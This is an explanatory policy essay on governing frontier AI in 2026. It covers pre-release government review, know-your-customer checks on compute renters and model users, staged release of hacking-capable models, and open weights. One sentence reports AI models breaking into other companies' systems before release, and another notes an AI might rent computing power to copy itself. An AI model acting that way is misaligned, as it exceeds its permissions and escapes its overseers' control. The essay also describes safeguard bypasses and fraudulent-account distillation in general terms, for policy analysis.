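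On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

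The two sides negotiated for more than two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed among other things to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

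Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, shortly before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had made such a request of an American company before a release. On June 26 OpenAI opened the model only to a small group of customers. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it sent the customers' names to the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step that should not become the default. On July 8 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a green light, and the general release followed a day later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many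 changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by its August deadline, but the White House would not publish it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). According to people briefed on its contents, the framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks," but defines neither term clearly (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who used it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still secret in mid-October.

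### Whether this is licensing

Critics on the left and the right have called the result a licensing system in all but name. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps created one only in combination, because the action against Anthropic threatens every developer that might ignore a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by June 26, adding that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a license.

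The White House denies all of this. "No such permission is required or granted", an official told Axios about GPT-5.6, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The denial has more to it than the critics allow. No published rule forbids a developer to release a model without a review, and OpenAI described what it received as a request. Nor did Commerce act against Anthropic for refusing a review, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable before the launch. The head of the department's export-control bureau told lawmakers that the letter rested on an evaluation of the model's risks, S&P Global reported. On this account, the government recalled a particular product because of a particular flaw, as it might recall a car. (It was also in a separate legal fight with Anthropic, which makes its motives harder to judge.)

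The denial's legal argument is weaker. The official said the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing, but Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and Section 5 preserves every power agencies hold under other laws. The order therefore did not stop Commerce from demanding an export license ten days after the president disclaimed licensing, and it would not stop Commerce from doing so again.

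The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) considers what happens if the 30 days run out while officials still have concerns. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but it would know it risked legal and financial retaliation. Tillipman describes less overt pressure through federal purchasing. An agency could favor bidders whose models have been through the review, and later accept no others. Contractors would then demand the same of their own suppliers, so a developer that had never signed a government contract could still be affected. Something similar happened with cloud computing, where security guidance became a practical condition of selling to federal agencies years before Congress wrote it into law.

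The critics are right about the pressure. Anthropic literally needed a license from June 12 to June 30, though only to give foreigners access. OpenAI held back a finished product until officials were satisfied, whether or not anyone called that permission. But the arrangement is a less dependable safeguard than a license, because officials do not have to reach a decision, and the developer is free to release if they say nothing. A company willing to anger the government can release anyway until some agency finds a power to stop it. Whether the public is protected depends each time on how much officials want to intervene and how much the company fears them. The system can therefore burden developers as much as a license would while protecting people little better than a voluntary review.

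### The case for asking first

Governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster, but licensing lets them act while the harm can still be prevented. Mark and Scher cite the FAA as an example of the usual pattern, since the United States set it up in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that people could recover in the same way from harm caused by an AI system more capable than humans.

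A licensing requirement also shifts the burden of proof. The developer, which holds most of the evidence, has to show that a model is safe enough to release, whereas officials would otherwise have to show that it is dangerous in order to stop it. If the evidence is thin, the model is not released. This matters a good deal because experts disagree about the basic risks.

Suppose that a review delays a release at a cost of C. Let p be the probability that the model would otherwise cause a catastrophe, d the probability that the review would find the flaw and get it fixed, and L the loss. The review is worth its cost if

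p × d × L > C

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 trillion, a delay costs $1 billion and the review finds half of all such flaws, p needs to be only 0.2% to justify the delay. (These figures are invented.) If the review finds one flaw in a hundred, p has to exceed 10%. The case for licensing therefore depends on the quality of the examination as well as the severity of the catastrophe. The relevant value of d is the one for flaws that the developer has missed, and officials who merely reread the developer's own evidence may find very few of those.

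The June episode offers some support for a government power to intervene. After a technical safeguard failed, the government cut off access to the model within three days of its release, and access was later restored with a better filter. No lawsuit could have moved that fast. But this was a power to recall a model after release, and officials used it only because outside researchers had found what the testing before release had missed. It also isn't clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, the withdrawal took a useful tool away from the public and barely hindered attackers. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, although it reports that researchers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

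### The case against

It is difficult to set a threshold for review, because any threshold treats some nearly identical models differently and "state-of-the-art" shifts with every release. If the criteria are too narrow, dangerous models will escape review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this possibility about the June order. The American threshold is also classified, so a developer cannot work out whether a planned model will cross it. Tillipman accepts that officials must keep test questions secret, because developers could otherwise prepare a model for them, but she sees no such reason to hide the standard. She would have CAISI publish a common method, let accredited outside testers apply it, and confine the secret material to an annex.

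The legal basis is another weak point. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for extending these grounds to every foreign person worldwide.

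It is doubtful that using a model involves an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department itself took the position, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this is a stretch, because the export rules do not treat the mere possibility of reconstructing a technology as a release of it.

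A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Mark and Scher had argued a year earlier that a licensing scheme for AI would need a new act of Congress, because courts are wary of agencies that claim sweeping powers under old statutes. A safeguard whose legal authority is this uncertain may fail the first time a developer with good lawyers challenges it in court.

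A developer also cannot easily appeal. Under Section 5(c), the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Tillipman observes that the NSA director could designate a model as covered even if its developer never asked for a ruling. A company that lost a federal contract as a result could challenge the contract terms, but probably not the classified test behind them.

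A statute could fix much of this. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. Such a law could also set a deadline for the decision and name the official who must make it.

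Delay would remain a drawback even under a well-written law. OpenAI complained that the limited preview kept its best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. Anthropic warned that if any narrow bypass were grounds for withdrawal, developers could release almost nothing, since no company can yet make a model that resists every bypass. A licensing authority would have to decide how much imperfection to tolerate, and the June letter included no guidance on this. The review also creates a small security risk because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, government systems holding details of the most powerful models would attract thieves.

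### What a review before release misses

Some harm happens before a model is released, as in OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Meta disclosed a similar breach in August, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A review in the last 30 days before release comes too late to prevent such accidents, yet in August officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. If a developer keeps a model for its own use, the review never happens. A license required before training would come early enough, but officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

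Even an excellent test can miss rare behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, and reviewers hold 100,000 realistic conversations with it. There is about a 90% chance that they never see the behavior. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day with the model, the behavior will occur about 100 times a day.

Other dangers arise only after approval, when users find new ways around the safeguards or connect the model to new tools. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of GPT-5.6 that no evaluation can cover every product configuration, multi-step attack or real-world use. Drug regulators handle a similar problem by continuing to monitor medicines after they go on sale. Anthropic has promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, but the June order does not require developers to do so.

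The order's classified test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold. Reviewing the newest closed models does nothing about abilities already available through older or open-weight models.

Finally, examining a model reveals little about who will use it. A bank's security team and a thief could both ask a model to find the flaws in the bank's software, and the model may give them the same answer. Officials seem to have recognized this in June, when they took an interest in which customers could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. They could consider each customer on a short list of organizations, but not each of the millions of people who sign up once a model goes on general sale.

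## Identity checks on customers

The same request to an AI model can come from a bank's security team or from a thief, so some safeguards check the customer instead of the model. Banks have checked their customers for decades. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to keep records and report large cash transactions to help investigators trace criminal money. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress also required them to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Bankers call this practice "know your customer", or KYC.

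Identity checks on customers have two uses in AI. Companies that rent out computing power, mostly cloud providers, can check who rents it, and AI developers can check who uses their strongest models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require the first kind of check. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a cloud provider can notice who is doing it, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes extra scrutiny only for customers who rent that much. A terrorist who asks a finished model for help doesn't rent an unusual amount of computing power, so only the company that provides the model has a chance to notice.

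### What each step can catch

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks begin with identification. The seller asks for a name, an address and a means of payment, and checks them against documents or other records. If the customer is a company, the seller also looks for the beneficial owner, the person who really controls it. This step catches people who are on a blacklist or cannot produce convincing papers, but not someone with a genuine passport, a clean record and bad intentions. Egan and Heim also mention that an AI system might try to rent computing power to copy itself. It would have to pass as a legitimate legal entity.

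The seller then rates each customer's risk, so that it can spend more effort on the riskier ones. A company with no history in the industry that orders a large number of advanced chips deserves a closer look. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes a California company, allegedly a front for chip smuggling, that was founded 20 days after the government began requiring licenses for the chips. Most new companies are innocent, so the seller can use a rating only to decide which customers to investigate further.

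Monitoring continues for as long as the customer has an account. It can catch people whose papers were in order and who misuse the service later. How much the seller sees depends on what it sells. A cloud provider bills by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that it can convert chip-hours into a total number of computing operations without reading the customer's data. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and each performs 400 trillion operations a second, the total is

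10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

A cloud provider can compare a customer's computing use with a legal threshold, but it still doesn't know what the customer is training. A developer that offers its own model online can read users' prompts, which reveal far more. With millions of users, it has to rely on software to flag suspicious prompts, and a request worded to get past the model's filter might get past that software too. Monitoring is therefore less independent of the technical safeguards than a passport check is.

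Reporting allows information from several providers to be combined. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and the customer in the example divides its work equally among four providers. Each provider sees fewer than 8 × 10²⁴ operations and has no reason to act. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government, and ask officials to explain how competitors can share this information without breaking antitrust law.

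The last step is refusing service, which includes closing accounts that are already open. The earlier steps only produce information, which prevents no harm unless someone acts on it. For Egan and Heim, the main advantage of controlling rented computing power is that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip.

### Checks on who rents computing power

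The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would have made American cloud providers take most of these steps. Each provider would have had to write a customer identification program and make its foreign resellers do the same. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, along with the names of any beneficial owners. It would have to form "a reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The program would also have to state when the provider should refuse, restrict or close an account because verification had failed. Providers would keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used.

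The proposal would also require providers to report foreign customers whose transactions could help train a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. It provided for audits and significant civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would be ineffective.

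Commerce has never made the proposal final. It was meant to carry out two presidential orders, and President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A smaller measure, the Cloud Security Act, came before Congress in June 2026. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let cloud providers tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but would not require them to.

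Binding KYC duties have arrived instead through export controls on chips. Until January 2026 Commerce presumed that it would refuse a license to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review for exporters that meet a list of conditions. Several of the conditions concern the buyer's own customers:

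- The exporter must get a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to the bureau, which is the part of Commerce that runs export controls. The procedures have to keep military users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company has its headquarters there.
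- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless the bureau agrees.

The license conditions leave much of the checking to a data center in China. To comply, the data center would have to turn away paying customers at a foreign government's request, and some of those customers may be connected to its own government. The bureau plans to confirm that what applicants certify is accurate. However, the chips will already be in China when a forbidden customer signs up, so the bureau can punish the exporter or refuse the next license, but it cannot switch anything off.

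A Chinese company could also rent American chips in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls did not forbid this until November 2026, because the Commerce Department did not count remote access as an export. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to give the department explicit power over remote access. The department then used its existing powers to issue the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since November 19. Data centers must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. They also need a license to supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

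"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200 chips. Data centers that are linked to work as one are counted together, so a customer can't avoid the threshold simply by splitting an order among them. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

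None of these measures would cover an American who rents computing power in the United States to train a dangerous model. The 2024 proposal exempted US citizens and companies, and the two export rules mainly target China and other rivals. The measures may slow a rival's AI program, as their drafters intended, but they offer almost no protection against a catastrophe that begins in the United States. Egan and Heim had meant their scheme to support domestic safety rules as well.

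### Checks on who uses a strong model

Anthropic checks the customers of its most capable models for hacking skills, though no law required it to. A filter strict enough to stop criminals also gets in the way of people who defend software. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the filter for customers who prove who they are and what they do. The program has had three tiers since October 2026.

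| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
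| Main evidence | Proof of identity, a description of the work | Also a professional record in security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that the lower tier blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual has to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs something harder to fake, such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services publicly, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent test report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can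 look up in a public registry, and it usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

The program relies partly on organizations' own attestations that they have security controls, including background checks in the two upper tiers, to keep outsiders from using their access. The user caps limit how many people could gain access through one mistaken approval. An organization that exceeds its cap through Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

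Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in the program by default to look for misuse, except for some organizations it has already exempted from data retention. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. In every tier, Anthropic still forbids extortion, attacks that destroy data on a large scale and anything that causes physical damage, and the safeguards against biological misuse do not change.

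The program makes a technical safeguard depend on a legal one. If Anthropic approves an impostor, the impostor also faces a weaker filter, so one mistake compromises both safeguards. The design can still be worthwhile because a company that gives defenders a separate route can apply a stricter filter to everyone else.

Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose that without the program Anthropic would have to run a moderate filter that lets through 30% of criminal requests. With the program, a strict filter lets through 10%, while approved customers face a loose one that would let through 80%. If e is the share of criminals who win approval, the share of criminal requests that get through is

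0.1 × (1 − e) + 0.8 × e = 0.1 + 0.7e.

At e = 2% this is 11.4%, much better than 30%. The program would do more harm than good only if it approved more than about 29% of criminals. But the criminals who get approved may well be the most capable ones, and counting requests doesn't measure how much more damage they could do.

### How often the checks fail

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one failure of customer checks. It accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Anthropic's Claude models to train their own. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers is called distillation, and it is legitimate with permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it says the three developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible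 for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

These figures count only the failures that Anthropic discovered. They don't give a failure rate, because Anthropic didn't publish how many fraudulent accounts it had turned away and couldn't know how many it had missed. The episode also doesn't test the stricter checks, since opening an ordinary account was easier than getting into the verification program is now. It is still a concern for ordinary accounts. The developers needed thousands of accounts to get millions of answers, and that volume helped Anthropic detect them, but someone planning a single attack might need only one account and ask it very little.

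Monitoring worked better than identity checks. Anthropic linked each campaign to a developer with high confidence, traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. It has since tightened verification for the types of account that fraudsters exploited most, including education, security research and startup accounts.

Banking and related trades offer a better test of identity checks. A shell company that nobody can trace to its real owner is among the best tools for moving criminal money, and international standards require the firms that set up companies to identify their clients. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this by sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for an anonymous company. According to one of the three, in Global Anticorruption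 Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), they posed as 21 fictitious customers, some of whom raised obvious warning signs of corruption or terrorism.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Contacting more firms improves a customer's chance of finding one that asks for no documents. If each reply independently has a 22% chance of coming from such a firm, the chance of finding at least one among ten replies is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%.

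The experimenters also varied what the customer wrote. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reported that mentioning international law had no significant effect, while offering to pay extra made firms less likely to comply. Customers who looked corrupt got fewer replies, but the firms that did reply to them were less careful than usual, whereas risk rating should make firms more careful with such customers. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues), a related study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, found that firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD complied significantly less than firms in tax havens or developing countries. So a country's wealth and general reputation are poor guides to how well its companies check their customers.

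The comparison with AI has limits. Thousands of firms sell shell companies, many of them small, and a customer needs only one careless seller. Only a few developers offer the most capable models, so a criminal has fewer places to try, at least until resellers add more. A large cloud provider also has more to lose than a small firm that registers companies. In 2025 US authorities imposed a $95 million administrative penalty on a supplier of chip-design software over exports to a blacklisted Chinese customer, Morrison Foerster reports. But the experimenters' finding about money is worrying for AI, because the customers who most resemble a frontier developer also spend the most.

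The amount of money laundering that know-your-customer (KYC) checks prevent is hard to measure. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. This is a very low rate if the aim is seizure, but it leaves out the criminals whom banks turned away and those who never tried because they expected to be caught. A safeguard against catastrophe needs to be judged on those cases. It also has less room for failure, because society can tolerate many missed cases of money laundering, whereas a customer check that stopped 99 people planning a biological attack and missed the hundredth could still end in disaster.

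### Privacy, exclusion and the value of a trail

Identity checks create collections of documents that thieves want. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) describes how a breach at a contractor of the chat service Discord exposed about 70,000 government IDs, which users had submitted to prove that they were adults. In September 2026 a criminal service offered scans of 153 million US and Canadian driver's licenses, which investigators reportedly traced to a company that checks IDs. The danger is the same wherever a company stores IDs, although Kolas is arguing against age checks on social media and most of those licenses came from checks in shops and other physical places. Storing customers' prompts as well increases the danger.

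Such breaches harm privacy and also let criminals use stolen identities to pass other companies' checks. Kolas cites an estimate that AI now plays a part in a quarter of malicious breaches. If AI models' own safeguards fail to prevent hacking, hackers can steal the documents that identity checks depend on, so a failure of technical safeguards can weaken legal ones. A company can reduce this risk by deleting the documents once it has checked them. The 2024 cloud proposal would have made this difficult, because it would have required providers to keep a copy or a description of each document they relied on.

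Checks also shut out honest people. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier of Anthropic's program, no matter how skilled they are, and a new testing firm may have to wait a year. People without a valid photo ID cannot verify as individuals. Anthropic says that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, and that its safeguards still sometimes block work it has approved. A badly run check can hinder defenders more than attackers if the attackers can buy access from a reseller.

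Supporters can answer that even a check that can be beaten is useful if it takes up the attacker's time and money and makes the attacker leave evidence. Anthropic's experience supports the point about evidence quite well, since payment records and other account data helped it connect anonymous-looking customers to named companies. Even forged papers can help an investigator if the forger reuses a payment card. An attacker whose account is closed also has to spend time and money on a new identity before trying again.

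How much a trail deters someone depends on who is leaving it. A criminal who hopes to spend the money has good reason to fear arrest. A company in a country that will not cooperate has much less reason to fear it, and Anthropic's response to the three Chinese developers consisted of better detection, tighter access and warnings to other companies and the authorities. A terrorist who expects to die may not care about being identified afterwards. In that case, the trail helps only if somebody reads it before the attack. That depends on monitoring and on the same software that has to recognize dangerous requests.

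## Limits on release and use

Customer checks cannot identify everyone who intends harm, so developers and governments also limit what people may do with a model and who outside the company can access it. The strength of these limits depends on who enforces them.

### Who enforces a limit

| Source of the limit | Example | What happens if someone breaks it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | EU ban on AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material | Fines, sometimes prosecution under other laws | The legislature |
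| Government order | US export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Penalties under export law | The agency that issued it |
| Contract | OpenAI's ban on reselling access to its hacking tools | Loss of access, possibly a lawsuit | The developer |
| Developer's own choice | Anthropic's refusal to put Mythos Preview on general sale | Usually nothing | The developer |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans what the European Commission calls "a very limited set" of harmful uses, such as scoring people on their social behavior. Under Article 99, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, authorities can fine a company that breaks a ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €1.4 billion.

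Two more bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added them, forbids developers to market a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards, such as refusal training or filters. A developer with adequate safeguards complies even if somebody later gets past them, though it must then take reasonable steps to correct the problem. For systems not intended to produce such material, the ban works mainly by requiring good technical safeguards, so it helps less once those fail.

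The Act deals with the dangers of biological weapons and attacks on computer systems through duties on the developers of the most capable models. None of its bans is aimed at these dangers, so the bans add little protection against a catastrophe.

A government order can address any danger that officials have the legal power to act on, and it binds a company that has refused a request. Anthropic had reportedly refused one before the June 2026 withdrawal, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

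Contract terms can be much more detailed than a statute, but they work only if the customer needs that particular seller. In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over limits on military use of Anthropic's Claude models. The department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left the military broad discretion.

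A developer can restrict its own model faster than anyone else can, because it has the test results first and needs nobody's permission. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. That month Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models, but these policies alone gave outsiders no power to change either decision.

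### Staged release

A developer that considers a model too dangerous for general sale can still give it to a few organizations first. Anthropic did this on April 7, 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write the code to exploit them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. All these organizations were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and set a price for use after that.

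In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements before joining, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary access. The lower level, Blue, gives approved users fewer refusals from most of OpenAI's general models when they do defensive work. The higher level, Red, adds specialized hacking models, and only organizations can apply for it. OpenAI requires users on both levels to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to pass the access on to their customers. The extra permissions stay off until an administrator or user turns them on. Blue users get fewer refusals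 from GPT-6 Sol but not yet from the stronger Astra. When OpenAI announced Astra's general release in September, it said the model's most powerful hacking abilities would go only to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Both programs are meant to give defenders time, but one developer's restrictions can do that only until another developer releases a comparable model without them. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model in April. The defenders' head start lasted because OpenAI planned to restrict its model too.

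Defenders found flaws quickly in that time. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly, because volunteers maintain many of these projects. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports so that they could keep up. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. Even if all 629 patches came after the April launch, maintainers patched only about three flaws a day, and at that pace the remaining 4,458 would take four years. The number left to fix is probably smaller, because some maintainers fix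 flaws without announcing it, and some reports may be mistaken, since many had not been independently checked. However, users remain exposed until they install the patches.

A project that supplies patches with its reports seems to get a larger share of issues fixed. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits write and test patches before maintainers review them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers accepted. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, compared with one known patch for every eight of Anthropic's reports. The two companies count different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

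In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that Glasswing had achieved much. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that Anthropic withheld the details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about the last point, attackers could have used those other models, and holding Mythos back gained little time. Anthropic's evidence to the contrary includes a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. As for the withheld details, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can check the details against it once they become public.

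### The cost to defenders

Every restriction on a hacking tool also keeps it from people who would use it to protect themselves. OpenAI has said it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", CyberScoop reported. By June, about 200 companies and governments had access to Mythos Preview, after organizations had spent two months lobbying for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic estimated that month that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A small hospital without access still had the same flaws and would face the same attackers once a comparable model spread.

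Supporters of these limits reply that defenders can benefit from a model without using it themselves. If one organization fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer. Giving the model to everyone also gives it to attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw. Open-source projects are also short of people to check and repair flaws, so giving many more people a tool for finding them would add to the backlog.

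This reply is less convincing for companies that can fix their own code. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that is generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Companies like these could probably have made good use of Mythos immediately.

Since August both developers have tried to give such companies their models' results without direct access to the models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a patch, an alert or a list of flaws, so the customer has no way to ask for an attack. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how it also offers its models through security companies' products. This is a better compromise than a short list of approved organizations, but a list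 of flaws in a popular open-source program would also help an attacker, so the risk depends largely on whether customers scan only their own code.

The objection also grows stronger over time. A restriction keeps a powerful tool from attackers only until they can get an equivalent elsewhere. After that, it hinders only defenders, and the developer should lift it.

### Models that can be switched off

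A developer can lift or tighten a restriction only while it hosts the model, because it cannot recall published weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that this makes open-weight models harder to keep safe. Supporters of open models see the same lack of control as an advantage, because no single company can control who uses them.

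A developer needs to be surer that a model is safe before publishing its weights than before hosting it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of containing an undiscovered flaw that would cause $10 million of damage a day. If the developer hosts the model and switches it off after three days, the flaw would cause $30 million of damage, so the expected loss is $3 million. If the developer publishes the weights and the world needs two years to adapt, the flaw would cause $7.3 billion of damage. To keep the expected loss at $3 million, the developer would have to reduce the chance of the flaw to about 0.04%, or one in 2,400.

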